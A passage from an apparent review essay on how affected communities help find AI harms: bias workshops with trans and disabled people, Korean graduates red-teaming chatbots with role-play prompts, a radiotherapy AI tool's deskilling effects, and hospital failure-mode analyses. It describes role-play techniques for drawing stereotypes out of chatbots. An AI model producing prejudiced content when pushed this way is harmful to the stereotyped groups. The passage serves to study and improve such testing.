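Other studies disagree on whether a model can do this kind of scoring. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) found that language models recognised some ableism but explained it without nuance and in a judgemental tone. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), disabled participants agreed with GPT-4o's annotations as much as with those of trained members of the disability community. A developer would need to repeat such a comparison for each new behaviour, with more than 20 replies per model.

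### The trial on five models

The five models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OLMo 2. All except Claude focused on negative experiences significantly more often when the character was trans or nonbinary. GPT-3.5 and OLMo also wrote more inspirational content about these characters. Only GPT-3.5 refused requests significantly more often when they mentioned transgender people. Developers have long since replaced all five models, so the scores describe older models, not current ones.

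The two Gemini models made transition the focus of about a fifth of their replies about transgender characters, and the other models did so less often. In the survey, 59 of 104 respondents said that transition should be the focus less than half the time. Every model met that standard, though someone who chose "less than half" might still find a fifth excessive.

Ungless and colleagues call the trial a "toy example". It used only creative requests and did not test medical advice or replies to hateful users, both of which workshop participants had ranked among the most urgent problems. These are harder to score. For example, someone with medical knowledge would have to judge the medical advice. The trial shows that a community's complaints can lead to tests that distinguish between models, but also that testers can easily end up measuring what is easiest to label instead of what the community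 ranked highest.

### A harm without a bad reply

One workshop participant feared a "loss of oral history" if trans people asked a model for advice instead of their elders. Another said that people who use generative AI are communicating with a machine instead of with each other, which might weaken community building. The taxonomy lists this under cultural harms.

Testing individual replies cannot show whether an assistant is leading people to talk less to their elders. An accurate and kind answer might even contribute more to this loss than a bad one, because the user would have less reason to ask anybody else. Testers could check parts of the problem. One participant worried that a model might recommend a bar as safe for young trans people when it was not. A tester could ask about bars in fifty towns and check the answers with people who live there, and could also count how often an assistant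 mentions local groups. But an assistant could do well on both tests while fewer and fewer people talked to their elders. Detecting this would require following people over several years.

It is also unclear how often a chatbot takes an elder's place, since some users may have no elder to ask. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 60 LGBTQ+ people and 13 others about using chatbots for advice on health and relationships. The LGBTQ+ respondents had used them less, although the comparison group was very small. Chatbot use depended partly on whether respondents had supportive people around them or could afford professional help.

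*Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine et al., 2026) describes a similar tension at a 90-minute workshop with 16 queer people at an AI conference. Participants who discussed a therapy chatbot worried that it would displace professional care, but acknowledged that access to it might outweigh the harm for people in unsupportive surroundings. The workshop's framework had a category for connections that a system creates or cuts off, which may have prompted the worry.

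Hobbs and colleagues recommend designing chatbots that build on, rather than replace, the ways LGBTQ+ people seek information from each other. This is a goal for designers, but testers can't use it to determine when an assistant has failed.

### Disabled people question a chatbot

Participants can also react to a model's actual replies. In *I wouldn't say offensive but* (Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues, 2023), 56 disabled people in 19 online focus groups questioned a chatbot about disability. The researchers supplied opening requests, such as one for a story about a disabled person completing a task, and participants decided what to ask next.

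In one of the chatbot's stories, a man in a wheelchair could not cross the street because there was no ramp, until a little girl came and carried him. A filter for toxic language would not flag this story. Participants objected that the chatbot portrayed disabled people as passive and ignored what they wanted, but they seldom called its replies offensive or toxic. *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter*, in which researchers put real questions from Quora to two models, likewise found that hostility to trans people was often subtle and that recognising it took knowledge of the community.

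A follow-up survey asked the disabled participants to rate replies for toxicity, insults and similar qualities. They thought these terms were a good start and proposed 33 more, including "dehumanizing" and "violation of autonomy". Gadiraju and colleagues used this feedback to write six questions for people who label a model's replies, including one about how far a statement violates someone's autonomy. These participants changed the scale on which testers would judge any reply about disability, whereas Ungless and colleagues' participants had mostly added behaviours to look for.

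The focus groups also found a distributional harm. When a request did not specify a disability, the chatbot mentioned wheelchairs more than anything else. The researchers confirmed this by counting across all the conversations. Some participants were inclined to excuse the chatbot's faults because they expected little of it. One said, "it's AI, you know?" Wenzel and Kaufman's participants had similarly low expectations of speech recognition.

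### When the community disagrees

In the second part of Ungless and colleagues' survey, 104 trans and nonbinary people said how a model should respond to a slur that some members of the community have reclaimed. The table shows how many thought the model probably or definitely should give each response. Participants could approve more than one.

| Response | User has clearly reclaimed the slur | Unclear |
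|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | 33 | 65 |
| Criticise the user and repeat the slur | 37 | 61 |
| Criticise the user without repeating the slur | 51 | 81 |
| Answer, repeating the slur where relevant | 69 | 27 |

Context explains much of the disagreement, since many respondents would accept a slur from a user who had clearly reclaimed it but not from a stranger. Still, 35 people thought the model should not repeat the word even when the user had clearly reclaimed it. Respondents split evenly on whether a model should ever produce a reclaimed slur.

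They also disagreed about hardship in fiction. Forty-one wanted stories about trans people to mention discrimination, poverty and similar experiences more often than other stories do, to reflect reality. Forty-seven wanted equal rates and 16 wanted lower ones. The trial counted a focus on negative experiences as a harm. A story can mention discrimination without focusing on it, so it could satisfy the 41 without counting as harmful. But a developer who trained a model only to lower its score on this test might also remove the realism that the 41 wanted.

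Only part of the affected group may therefore see a "stakeholder-defined" failure as a failure. Anyone who uses the phrase should say how many people objected and in what situation. For slurs, a developer could write one set of prompts in which users say they use the word for themselves and another in which they don't. The two sets would need different scoring rules, and the developer could publish the survey figures beside the results to keep the minority's view visible.

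Disabled people disagree about language too. Some prefer "disabled person" and others "person with a disability". Gadiraju and colleagues' participants suggested that a model could ask users what they want from a story. It could also ask which wording they prefer. That would work in a private conversation, but not when someone asks an assistant to write a leaflet for a thousand readers who disagree.

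## Stigmatised graduates test chatbots for stereotypes

In participatory red-teaming, members of an affected group attack a working system. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, gave 20 students and graduates of South Korean regional universities 45 minutes to draw out prejudice against people like themselves from commercial chatbots. The disabled people who questioned a chatbot in focus groups could follow their curiosity and were not asked to make it misbehave.

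### A prejudice that looks like a fair judgement

The stereotype concerns graduates of universities outside the Seoul area, known by the derogatory Korean word *jibangdae*. According to Kim and colleagues, employers may rate a regional graduate below someone from an elite university for identical work, and a university's name also matters in dating and marriage. A student's chances of entering an elite university depend on family income and home address as well as effort, and some students who qualify stay near home for money or family reasons. Outsiders still readily excuse the unequal treatment because they see a degree as a fair measure of effort.

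A developer whose policy lists race, gender and religion might leave out prejudice about education, but it could have learned without a workshop that Koreans judge each other this way. *KoBBQ* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a Korean bias test, already included educational background as one of its 12 categories. Many of its questions describe two people without revealing which one did something, then ask who did it. The right answer is "unknown", so a model that keeps naming the stereotyped person shows a bias. GPT-4 correctly chose "unknown" more than 96 percent of the time across all categories.

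A multiple-choice test does not measure what a chatbot will write about a job candidate or a blind date, so that score could have misled a developer into thinking the problem was nearly solved. If Kim and colleagues' participants added anything, it was probably the situations they tried rather than the general category.

### Forty-five minutes with a chatbot

Participants chose which product to test, and most chose ChatGPT. Before starting, they had a 20-minute introduction to AI bias and red-teaming, and they could consult a sheet of general prompting ideas. For each attempt, they saved the whole conversation, rated the harm, explained the rating and marked the decisive passage.

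They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. Attempts averaged about seven exchanges, and the longest took 26. Most participants failed at first but improved quickly after their first success.

Participants drew many of the situations from their own lives. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. The tutor asked for a scene in which a parent interviews a regional graduate and then gossips about the interview with a friend. Others wrote about relatives belittling a student over a meal, or a job candidate who could not hide a regional accent. When a reply made participants uneasy in a familiar way, they asked more about it.

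In the tutoring scene, the chatbot added, unprompted, that the tutor looked shabby and lacked confidence. Participants marked 17 additions of this kind. More often, in 35 cases, a reply assumed that regional graduates were inferior or Seoul graduates superior. In 27 cases the chatbot described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it, and some replies advised the participant to overcome discrimination through personal effort.

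These subtler faults are more useful to a developer than the open insults, because participants had asked for many of the insults. In 37 attempts, they told the model to speak as a prejudiced person. A novelist might make the same request, and a model that always refused could not help with a story about snobbery. In some of the 14 ambiguous cases, participants themselves thought they had asked for the stereotype too directly.

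The 52 successes are also not a failure rate, because participants reused whatever had worked. One used the same kind of role play in five of eight attacks. To measure how often ordinary users would encounter the stereotype, a tester would have to send many ordinary requests.

### Whether belonging to the group makes a better tester

Participants believed their experience gave them an advantage. One said that someone who had not lived with the stereotype "can't ask deeper questions". The study could not test this, because no outsiders did the same task and participants judged their own success.

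Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at Google as evidence. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 225 people in the United States attack a language model in 8,360 conversations. Some attacks tried to elicit hate speech or stereotypes about groups defined by race and gender. The researchers assigned half of these attacks to members of the targeted group and half to outsiders, and also compared how members and outsiders rated the conversations.

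| Measure | Members of the targeted group | Outsiders | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated the hate-speech rule as broken | 50% | 41% | Yes |
| Rated the stereotype rule as broken | 44% | 41% | No |
| Rated either kind of rule as broken | 45% | 39% | Yes |
| Succeeded in breaking the rule they were attacking | 26% | 29% | No |

This is weaker evidence than Kim and colleagues suggest when they cite it as showing that members rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did. Only 17 percent of the conversations had raters from both groups, so part of the gap could come from differences between the conversations. The clear gap was in hate speech. For stereotypes, the subject of the Korean study, the gap was three percentage points and could be due to chance.

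The last row is the most direct evidence on the participants' claim, and it shows no sign that members were better attackers. This evidence is not conclusive. Weidinger and colleagues told attackers which rule to break, which group to target and how aggressive to be, leaving less room for personal experience. Two groups with equal success rates may also find quite different faults, and the researchers did not compare the kinds of fault each group found.

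Members and outsiders seemed to notice different things. Members more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders more often excused a reply because it contained a disclaimer, but they also more often faulted the model for letting a user's offensive remark pass. The Korean participants frequently made that last complaint too, so some of what they noticed may be visible to anyone.

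*Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* reports a similar gap for disability. Nondisabled people rated comments as less ableist than disabled people did. Disabled participants also judged that some comments were not ableist after some language models had rated them too harshly, including one that explained how a slur affects people with dwarfism. Members of a group can therefore correct false alarms as well as misses. The evidence so far suggests that belonging to the group helps people more with judging a chatbot's replies than with provoking them.

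Participants can lose even this advantage during a session. Those in Kim and colleagues' study struggled with replies that used statistics or orderly arguments to support the stereotype. One felt "overpowered by logic". Many tried to be objective and rated such replies as safe despite feeling uncomfortable with them. They were setting aside the reaction that made them useful as judges, so some of the 16 "unsuccessful" attempts may have exposed chatbot failures.

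### What the session cost participants

Surveys before and after the task showed large rises in distress and negative feelings. Both rises had an effect size of about 1, meaning the average change was about as large as the spread of changes between people. If the changes in distress followed a bell curve, roughly six in seven participants would have ended the task more distressed than they began.

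Participants also became more conscious of stigma, and their regard for their own group fell, though the drop was only just statistically significant. Their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. A study of 20 people could easily miss a small decline, though Kim and colleagues describe self-esteem as stable. The harder participants felt they had worked, the more their self-esteem tended to fall.

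Five of the 20 participants reacted strongly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and began to accept the chatbot's statements instead of contesting them. Several took the replies as evidence of what other Koreans secretly thought. "It feels like the whole world is speaking to me," one said. Replies from a chatbot asked to play a bigot are poor evidence of public opinion, though knowing this may not make them hurt less.

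Some participants were relieved when their attacks failed and glad to see the chatbot defend them. Failing could also be painful. One man who never succeeded was ashamed of having tried to get ChatGPT to acknowledge that he was inferior.

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, explain that this work may differ from content moderation because moderators look at harmful material, while red-teamers play a harmful role and help produce it. This can cause guilt as well as disgust. The paper cites a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants showed physical signs of stress when giving electric shocks to a learner they knew was not real. They showed less stress when the learner communicated only by text. The experiment is an analogy for testing chatbots, but it fits some of the Korean interviews. One participant felt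 guilty about writing as a prejudiced person and about presenting other graduates' experiences as their own.

Most participants nevertheless spoke well of the session and wanted to take part again. Fourteen thought 45 minutes was too short. Participants described a new sense of agency, having moved from relying on AI to challenging it on behalf of their community. They often felt both proud and hurt, and one said that succeeding so well had made her angry.

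The research team interviewed participants soon after the task, having introduced red-teaming to them as a way to make AI safer. That setting encourages people to see their effort as worthwhile. The team did not follow up later, so it is unknown how long the distress or the sense of agency lasted. The study also had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the distress came from seeing one's own group insulted and how much from handling any offensive text.

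### Protecting the people who test

Kim and colleagues planned their safeguards with a counselling psychologist. They warned applicants about offensive content, screened out those with certain signs of trauma, and explained the risks again just before the session. Participants could stop at any time and still receive full pay, and one ended the task ten minutes early. Researchers with training in counselling psychology watched for distress. Afterwards, participants rested, did a guided breathing exercise, gave an interview, and were told in a debriefing that discomfort was a normal response. They also received contact details for free counselling, and none reported lasting distress.

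Participants took the second survey before the rest and debriefing, so the figures probably reflect them near their worst and can't be used to judge whether these safeguards helped. Kim and colleagues also suggest teaching participants beforehand how models produce biased text, and counting a good reply as a finding. Counting good replies would reduce the pressure to keep going until the chatbot says something cruel, and would give developers examples of replies the group likes. One participant complained that the chatbots had many ways to discriminate but kept repeating the same safe answer.

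Pendse and colleagues borrow further measures from other professions, though they did not test them on red-teamers. Actors use "de-roling" exercises to separate themselves from a character after a performance. Red-teamers could similarly keep a separate username or computer profile for the work. They could discuss how an attack felt as well as whether it worked, and managers could vary their assignments.

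Dividing the work might protect group members more. They could supply the situations and judge a limited number of replies, while other testers tried to provoke the chatbot. This might lose little, since outsiders in Weidinger and colleagues' experiment broke the rules about as often as members did. But it would also take away the part that many of the Korean participants found most rewarding, so members who want to attack the system themselves should still have the choice.

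### Speculating first, probing later

The main advantage of probing over speculation is that it produces saved conversations. An engineer can read what the chatbot wrote, repeat the request and check whether a later version still fails. The older people in San Francisco could describe how a voice assistant might expose someone's drug use, but they could not show that any assistant would do it. However, an engineer cannot tell from one transcript how common a fault is.

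Probing also can't begin until there is a working system. Singh and colleagues see a resulting power asymmetry in public red-teaming events, where the public can evaluate systems but has no say in shaping them. A short session is also more likely to reveal faults that appear within one conversation. Nobody in the Korean study could have seen an employer's assistant rank regional graduates slightly lower across a thousand applications, or a school-leaver give up on a career after months of discouraging advice. Participants in a speculative workshop can consider both possibilities.

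A developer building an assistant to give career advice and screen job applications could start with a workshop while the design can still change. Regional graduates would describe how employers had treated them, then imagine the assistant in the same situations and trace the consequences. Facilitators would turn the results into failure modes, so "It looks down on us" might become "it scores an application lower when only the name of the university changes".

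Once a working version existed, testers would begin with plain requests. They could submit several hundred pairs of applications that differed only in the university, to see whether the bias appears when nobody asks for it. Afterwards, they would try to provoke it. Members of the group and outsiders would then rate the same replies without knowing who had produced them. Volunteers from the group could also explore freely, since a surprising reply may lead them to a question that nobody asked in the workshop.

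The developer would bring any unexpected results back to the group. If the assistant kept describing regional graduates as lacking in confidence, participants could work out what would happen when a recruiter or a parent read this, and add those situations to the next tests. The testers should also report which predicted failures they did not find. Some of those predictions will be wrong, but a few may concern harms that develop too slowly to show up in a test.

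## A hospital planning tool followed for a year

Researchers who follow a system's users for long enough may find harms that develop too slowly for a test to catch. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, spent a year with cancer specialists who had just begun to use RadPlan (a pseudonym), an AI tool that proposes radiation treatment plans. The hospital group that bought the tool has five sites in North America.

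In radiotherapy, an oncologist directs the patient's care, a medical physicist fine-tunes the machines, and a dosimetrist draws up a plan to give the tumour enough radiation while sparing healthy organs. RadPlan drafts this plan, and staff then accept, change or reject it. The 42 participants were 15 oncologists, 12 physicists, 7 dosimetrists and 8 hospital administrators. Over 12 months, the researchers held five workshops and 24 interviews, and observed 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud while they worked.

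RadPlan is a specialist work tool, not a general assistant. Users don't converse with it, and it does one job, which many of them had done for years without it. But like an assistant, it quickly produces a draft that is usually good enough, and a person has to decide how carefully to check it. A programmer who asks an assistant for code faces the same decision. The study's findings about checking may therefore apply to assistants too, but the study offers no evidence on failures that arise in conversation.

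### The order in which concerns appeared

By the first workshop, in month 2, planning was about 15 percent faster and the plans were slightly better. Participants drew stick-figure stories of "a day with RadPlan". Most of the stories were about what had become easier, and a few mentioned shortcuts.

By month 3 some clinicians were uneasy. "My intuition is rusting," a senior oncologist said. One dosimetrist, who used to work out three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two after seeing RadPlan's. Nobody had made an error because of this, so the hospital's performance figures still looked excellent. "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?" an administrator asked. Ehsan and colleagues call such changes asymptomatic. At the staff's request, they added a log to RadPlan that showed who had changed or approved a plan, when and why.

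From about month 6, people described losses they had noticed in their own work. By month 9, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower or less skilled at planning by hand. In one workshop, a couple of dosimetrists made a plan without AI at the researchers' request and took longer than they once would have.

Worries about professional identity became prominent from month 8. Staff who had called RadPlan a "teammate" in the early months now spoke of becoming "AI babysitters". They expected to keep their jobs but feared losing the part that needed a specialist.

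This is weak evidence of how much skill anyone lost. Participants judged themselves, there was no comparison hospital, and Ehsan and colleagues give no timings for the exercise without AI. The researchers also expected delayed harm and asked interviewees how "sharp" their intuition felt. The evidence for the order in which concerns emerged is somewhat better, because the core interview questions stayed the same all year. But the workshop activities changed, and people used RadPlan differently partway through because of the log.

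Some participants tried to keep their skills from slipping. One made at least one plan a week without RadPlan. Another started a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted RadPlan's output before running it, and whoever came closest won a coffee.

### The questions they wished someone had asked

In the third workshop, participants looked through the log and their earlier drawings, then drafted "questions we wish someone had asked before we deployed RadPlan". The paper dates this workshop to month 5 in one place and month 6 in another. Unlike people doing a premortem, these participants had lived through the failure. In the last two workshops, they turned their drafts into nine questions.

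| Who should answer | Questions, in paraphrase |
|---|---|
| The people using the tool | Which parts of the work give it meaning? Which skills could fade, and what practice would keep them? What would show that someone trusts the tool too much? |
| The people building it | How will users know when not to rely on it? Which tasks do workers actually want to hand over? How can users adjust its help to the risk, and how will it learn from their corrections? |
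| The organisation | Which tasks should stay with people? What will happen to the time saved? Who can overrule the tool without penalty, and who answers for the harm if it is wrong? |

None of the questions is directly about whether RadPlan gets the dose right. A developer could test thousands of its plans and still be unable to answer most of the questions. Some lead to failure modes that a hospital could look for. For one oncologist, for example, three approvals in a row without real scrutiny were a signal to review a case with the AI off. From the first week, a hospital could count one-click approvals of borderline plans.

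Questions like these are easier to write in month 6 than before the tool arrives. Ehsan and colleagues tested them with seven new clinical participants and ten people from software teams, who applied them to scenarios they had made up. In the software scenario, an assistant wrote code that rounded pennies the wrong way, and a junior engineer merged it without reading it. Both groups found the questions useful, but no hospital has yet used them before deployment and then checked whether its staff keep their skills.

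### Unimagined, or imagined and set aside

RadPlan was already in use when the first workshop took place, so nobody knows what participants would have predicted beforehand. Some had expected negative effects. Loss of skill is also an old worry about automation, and the paper cites evidence that endoscopists became worse at working without AI. A group of clinicians could probably have identified this risk within an hour.

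Workshop participants could have forecast that staff might lose skills, but they would have found it harder to say what that loss would be like for the staff themselves. One physicist said that RadPlan's suggestions "all start to look 'right' to me", even when they were not perfect. Someone in that position has lost part of the ability needed to notice the problem. The more specific findings, that staff stopped drawing up alternatives by month 3 and that beginners trusted the tool even in complex cases, came from watching people use RadPlan.

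A harm may be missing from a workshop's final list because nobody imagined it, because somebody raised it and was told it was unlikely, or because everyone knew about it but didn't think it belonged there. Only watching the system in use can catch a harm that nobody imagined. A harm that the group judged unlikely should stay on the list, with its estimated likelihood and a date for reviewing it. If people knew about a harm but left it out, the organisers probably need to ask a broader question.

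To tell these cases apart, organisers need a record made before release that includes the rejected ideas. Interviews afterwards are a poor substitute, because people who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it.

### How often teams foresee what happens

Hospitals have records of this kind because many use failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team of staff maps the steps of a process and lists what could go wrong at each one. The team then scores each possible failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, likelihood and how hard it would be to detect. Researchers can later compare the list with the incidents that staff report.

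*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) makes this comparison for two antibiotics at two English hospitals, using three years of incident reports. The other three comparisons come from radiotherapy. *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2015) covers the planning of a precisely targeted treatment. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) covers a British lung cancer service that treated 750 patients in two years. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) follows a German department for 15 months.

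| Study | Failure modes the team had listed | Recorded incidents compared | Incidents of a kind the team had listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | Two teams' lists | 22 | 13 (59%) |
| Yang and colleagues | 63 | 33 | 20 (61%) |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | 36 | 38 | 25 (66%) |
| Kornek and colleagues | 23 | 37 | 22 (59%) |

In each study, the team had foreseen about six in ten incidents. The agreement is striking but partly luck, because the numbers are small and the studies counted different things. The German figure leaves out incidents that staff classed as mere inconveniences. A broadly worded entry such as "planner produces undeliverable plan" also matches more incidents than a narrow one. Yang and colleagues' team missed 13 of the 33 failures that staff had reported, or 39 percent. They report 17 percent because they divide the 13 by all 76 failures on either list.

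Most of the failures the teams missed were ordinary. Seven of the nine incidents that Shebl and colleagues' teams had not listed were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. Nine of the 13 surprises at the lung cancer service were delays or problems with appointment times. Gilmore and Rowbottom explain that their team had discussed people doing the wrong thing but not people doing nothing. Hospital staff surely know that doses get missed and appointments slip, so the teams probably knew about these failures and left them out. Only one of the 13 surprises, a software fault that the manufacturer called rare and unpredictable, looks like something nobody could have imagined.

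The studies differ on whether the missed failures were less serious. They were less severe in Yang and colleagues' study, but the 16 failure modes that the German department added after reading incident reports had about the same risk scores as its original 23. One of the 16 involved AI. A model that outlines tumours automatically could mark unhealthy but non-cancerous tissue as a target, and a patient might then receive radiation there.

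Teams are worse at judging likelihood than at naming failures. Shebl and colleagues found little relation between how often the teams expected a failure and how often staff reported it. The one failure that a team expected every three or four days was rated "rare" in the incident database.

Teams usually multiply the three scores, which can also rank a frequent nuisance above a catastrophe. At the lung cancer service, calling the wrong patient for treatment scored 10 for severity but 2 on each of the other two scales. The product was 40, which put it 31st of 36. A positioning error of less than 5 millimetres scored 4, 9 and 7, a product of 252, and came fourth. Workshop organisers who multiply likelihood by severity risk the same result, and would do better to look at the most severe failures separately.

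### Whether a second team would say the same

If a method finds most of the failures in a system, two teams using it should produce similar lists. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) tested this at a London service that monitors patients on the blood-thinning drug warfarin. They formed two groups of five, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One group spent six hours, including lunch, on a healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis. The other spent two hours on a quicker method that asks "what if" about each step. Both groups had the same facilitators and map of the service.

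The quicker workshop found 61 risks and the longer one found 72. Only 17 of the 61 had a full match on the longer workshop's list, and only 16 of the 72 had one on the quicker workshop's list. None of the 12 risks that the longer workshop rated highest had a full match.

Potts and colleagues used this overlap to estimate how many risks neither group had found. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. They mark one catch, release it, and count the marked fish in the next catch. Few marked fish mean a large population. With each partial match counted as half, the calculation gives about 190 risks in total, of which the two groups had found roughly 110. The estimate is rough because it assumes that every risk is equally easy to find. Obvious risks tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimated total too low.

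The groups differed in method, time and membership, so it is unclear which difference caused the mismatch. But Potts and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which two hospital teams used the same method on the same process, and again identified only a few of the same risks.

Teams may agree better when they score a list that somebody else has written, which is much easier than thinking of the failures themselves. In *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy*, two groups rated the same failures and only 5 percent of their combined scores differed significantly. Disagreement can also be informative. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, two hospitals analysed the same kind of whole-body radiotherapy, and differences in their ratings often reflected differences in how they worked.

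The map that both London groups used strongly affected what they found, because it covered only steps under the service's own control. Communication with other services, particularly family doctors, hardly appeared on either list, although earlier investigations had identified it as a key problem. Another known problem was whether patients understood their treatment. Someone in the longer workshop raised this, but the group "parked" it because it did not fit the map, and left it out of the results.

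### Why this may not apply to assistants

Hospital teams analyse a process they carry out every day, with known steps and a fixed purpose. A general assistant has neither, and workshop participants may be discussing a version that does not exist yet. They may never have seen the system fail, and the developer may replace the model before anyone can check their forecasts. For these reasons, they will probably foresee fewer than six in ten incidents.

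On the other hand, people who don't start from a process map have no reason to set aside a concern that doesn't fit it. Patients would be quick to mention that nobody had explained the new dose. A workshop with affected people might therefore be better at finding the failures that the London groups left out. We can't tell from the hospital studies, because their teams consisted of staff.

None of the four comparisons with incident records tested forecasts of slow harms either, because they counted events that somebody could report on a particular day. If RadPlan's hospital had run the same comparison, the dosimetrists' loss of skill would probably not have counted as an incident.

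### Checking a workshop's list against incident records

A developer could still copy much of the hospitals' procedure. The organisers would date the workshop's list and finalise its wording before release. Afterwards, someone who had not attended would compare each reported incident with the list. The share of incidents that match would show how much the participants foresaw, and the rest would be added to the list.

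The German department built this into its reporting system. Staff reporting a problem saw a button for each failure the team had predicted and another for a new issue. They sent 304 reports in 15 months. Kornek and colleagues found that when the screen showed too many predicted failures, people saved time by skipping them and choosing "new issue". An assistant's feedback button would also need a short list, or someone to sort the reports later.

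Nobody reported 12 of the German team's 23 predicted failures, but a forecast with no matching incident is not necessarily wrong. Some of these failures were rare, and others may have gone unreported. Existing safeguards may also have prevented some, in which case deleting those forecasts and relaxing the safeguards would be a mistake.

A developer with no incidents of its own could use public records. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified 499 incidents from two public databases in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, recording the harm, who was harmed and what went wrong. Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system, so a workshop that invited only an assistant's users would leave out the kinds of people harmed in many of these cases.

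The records are a poor guide to how common a harm is. Malicious use appeared in 198 of the 499 incidents. Many of these involved faked images, voices or video, which journalists readily report. Over-reliance and job loss appeared once each, though 19 incidents involved a loss of creativity or critical thinking. Li and colleagues point out that both databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over months seldom enter them. People also hide unapproved use of AI at work. When it was unclear from a report whether anyone had been harmed, the researchers assumed the worst case, as they did for a user whom a chatbot had persuaded to have a dog put down.

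Past incidents can also suggest failures that a workshop has missed. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) built a system that takes a description of a new AI product and ranks past incidents by how relevant they seem. It draws on 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products. After 21 people familiar with AI tried it, the researchers used their comments to add 13 criteria, such as which vulnerable groups a failure affects and what safeguards exist. A language model rated the system's suggestions above those of a generic baseline 86.2 percent of the time before the criteria were added and 91.4 percent afterwards.

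Those percentages measure only how relevant the suggestions seemed. A language model also supplied the ratings on which Tang and colleagues trained the system. They did not check whether products later suffered the failures it had suggested. They could check this by giving the system only incidents from before a certain date, then following the products for two years. Until they do, its suggestions can serve as prompts, like the risk cards in the Global AI Dialogues.

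### Preparedness as well as prediction

Defenders can reply that these exercises have purposes besides prediction. Potts and colleagues suggest that making staff more aware of risk may improve safety as much as identifying particular hazards does. A team that has discussed one way a patient could get the wrong dose may be quicker to spot another.

RadPlan gives this argument some support. The physicist who bets a coffee on the tool's next plan will be better placed to notice a fault, even without having predicted any particular one. Gilmore and Rowbottom make a related point about software faults that nobody could have foreseen, which a hospital must rely on general safeguards and the skill of its staff to catch. Loss of skill is therefore worse than an ordinary failure on a list, because it weakens the defence against every failure the list has missed.

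But organisers cannot excuse a wrong list just by saying that the workshop prepared people. That is a claim about what people do afterwards, and researchers can test it. In London, four of the five people in the longer workshop said that it had changed their understanding of the risks in their work, compared with one of five in the shorter one. A better test would be to plant a fault in a practice version of the system some weeks later and compare how quickly participants and colleagues who had not attended noticed it.

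## Whether workshops find harms that developers miss

Workshop participants could foresee most of the incidents that later happen and still add nothing if the developer's testers had already foreseen the same ones. To measure what a workshop adds, organisers need to know what the developer had found as well as what the participants said.

### Five conditions

Five things have to be true before anyone can say that a workshop found a failure the developer had missed.

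1. Affected people know of the failure, or can work it out from what they know.
2. The workshop gets them to describe it, and the organisers keep the description.
3. The developer's own testing had not found it.
4. The system really behaves that way.
5. The description is specific enough for a tester to look for it.

In the invented housing example, a tenant complained in a note that her appointment messages went to her former husband. A tester could check for this problem, but the note doesn't yet show that a developer missed it, because the assistant had not been built and nobody had asked its supplier what the tests would cover.

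The table applies the five conditions to the six cases.

| Case | Do affected people know? | Does the workshop draw it out? | Was it new to the developer? | Does the system do it? | Is it specific? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Workshops and Scandinavian design projects | Yes | Yes, according to the organisers | No systematic comparison | Sometimes; many groups discussed plans or mock-ups | Faults in mock-ups yes, wall notes often no |
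| Older adults and a home voice assistant | Yes | Yes | No comparison | Unknown; the assistant was unfinished | Partly |
| Companion chatbots | Unclear; one study used people playing developers | Yes, and researchers counted the results | No comparison with a real developer | Unknown; the products were fictional | Yes, where the instructions demanded it |
| Trans and nonbinary people and language models | Yes | Yes, with examples on display | Partly; researchers listed their own findings first | Yes, for a few behaviours | Often |
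| Regional graduates in South Korea | Yes | Yes, by probing chatbots | No comparison | Yes, in the participants' judgement | Yes, with saved conversations |
| RadPlan | Yes, after months of use | Yes, but after deployment | No comparison | Partly; staff judged their own skills | Partly |

The strongest evidence is about what participants know and whether a workshop draws it out, partly because researchers choose participants for their knowledge. Kim and colleagues, for example, chose 20 of 117 applicants partly for their experience of the stereotype. The exception is the companion chatbot study by Govers and colleagues, in which participants played the role of developers.

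Often no one knows whether the system really fails in the way participants predict, because a workshop held early enough to influence the design has no system to test. Access to a working chatbot doesn't fully solve this, because someone still has to decide what counts as a failure. In the Korean study, participants who were more sensitive to bias recorded more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.49). They may have been better at attacking, or they may have judged similar replies more strictly.

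Vagueness is the easiest problem to fix, because any organiser could tell teams how precise to be and show them an example, as Govers and colleagues did.

### What the developer already knew

None of the six cases includes a developer's full test results, partly because of secrecy. Feffer and colleagues found no standard for reporting what red-teaming uncovers. Only one of the exercises they examined, an early test of Anthropic's Claude, led to the release of a full set of attacks, 38,961 in all. Developers described findings about national security, or about models already in public use, as "too sensitive" to share. Govers and colleagues cite a review that found confidentiality agreements generally hide red-teaming practice.

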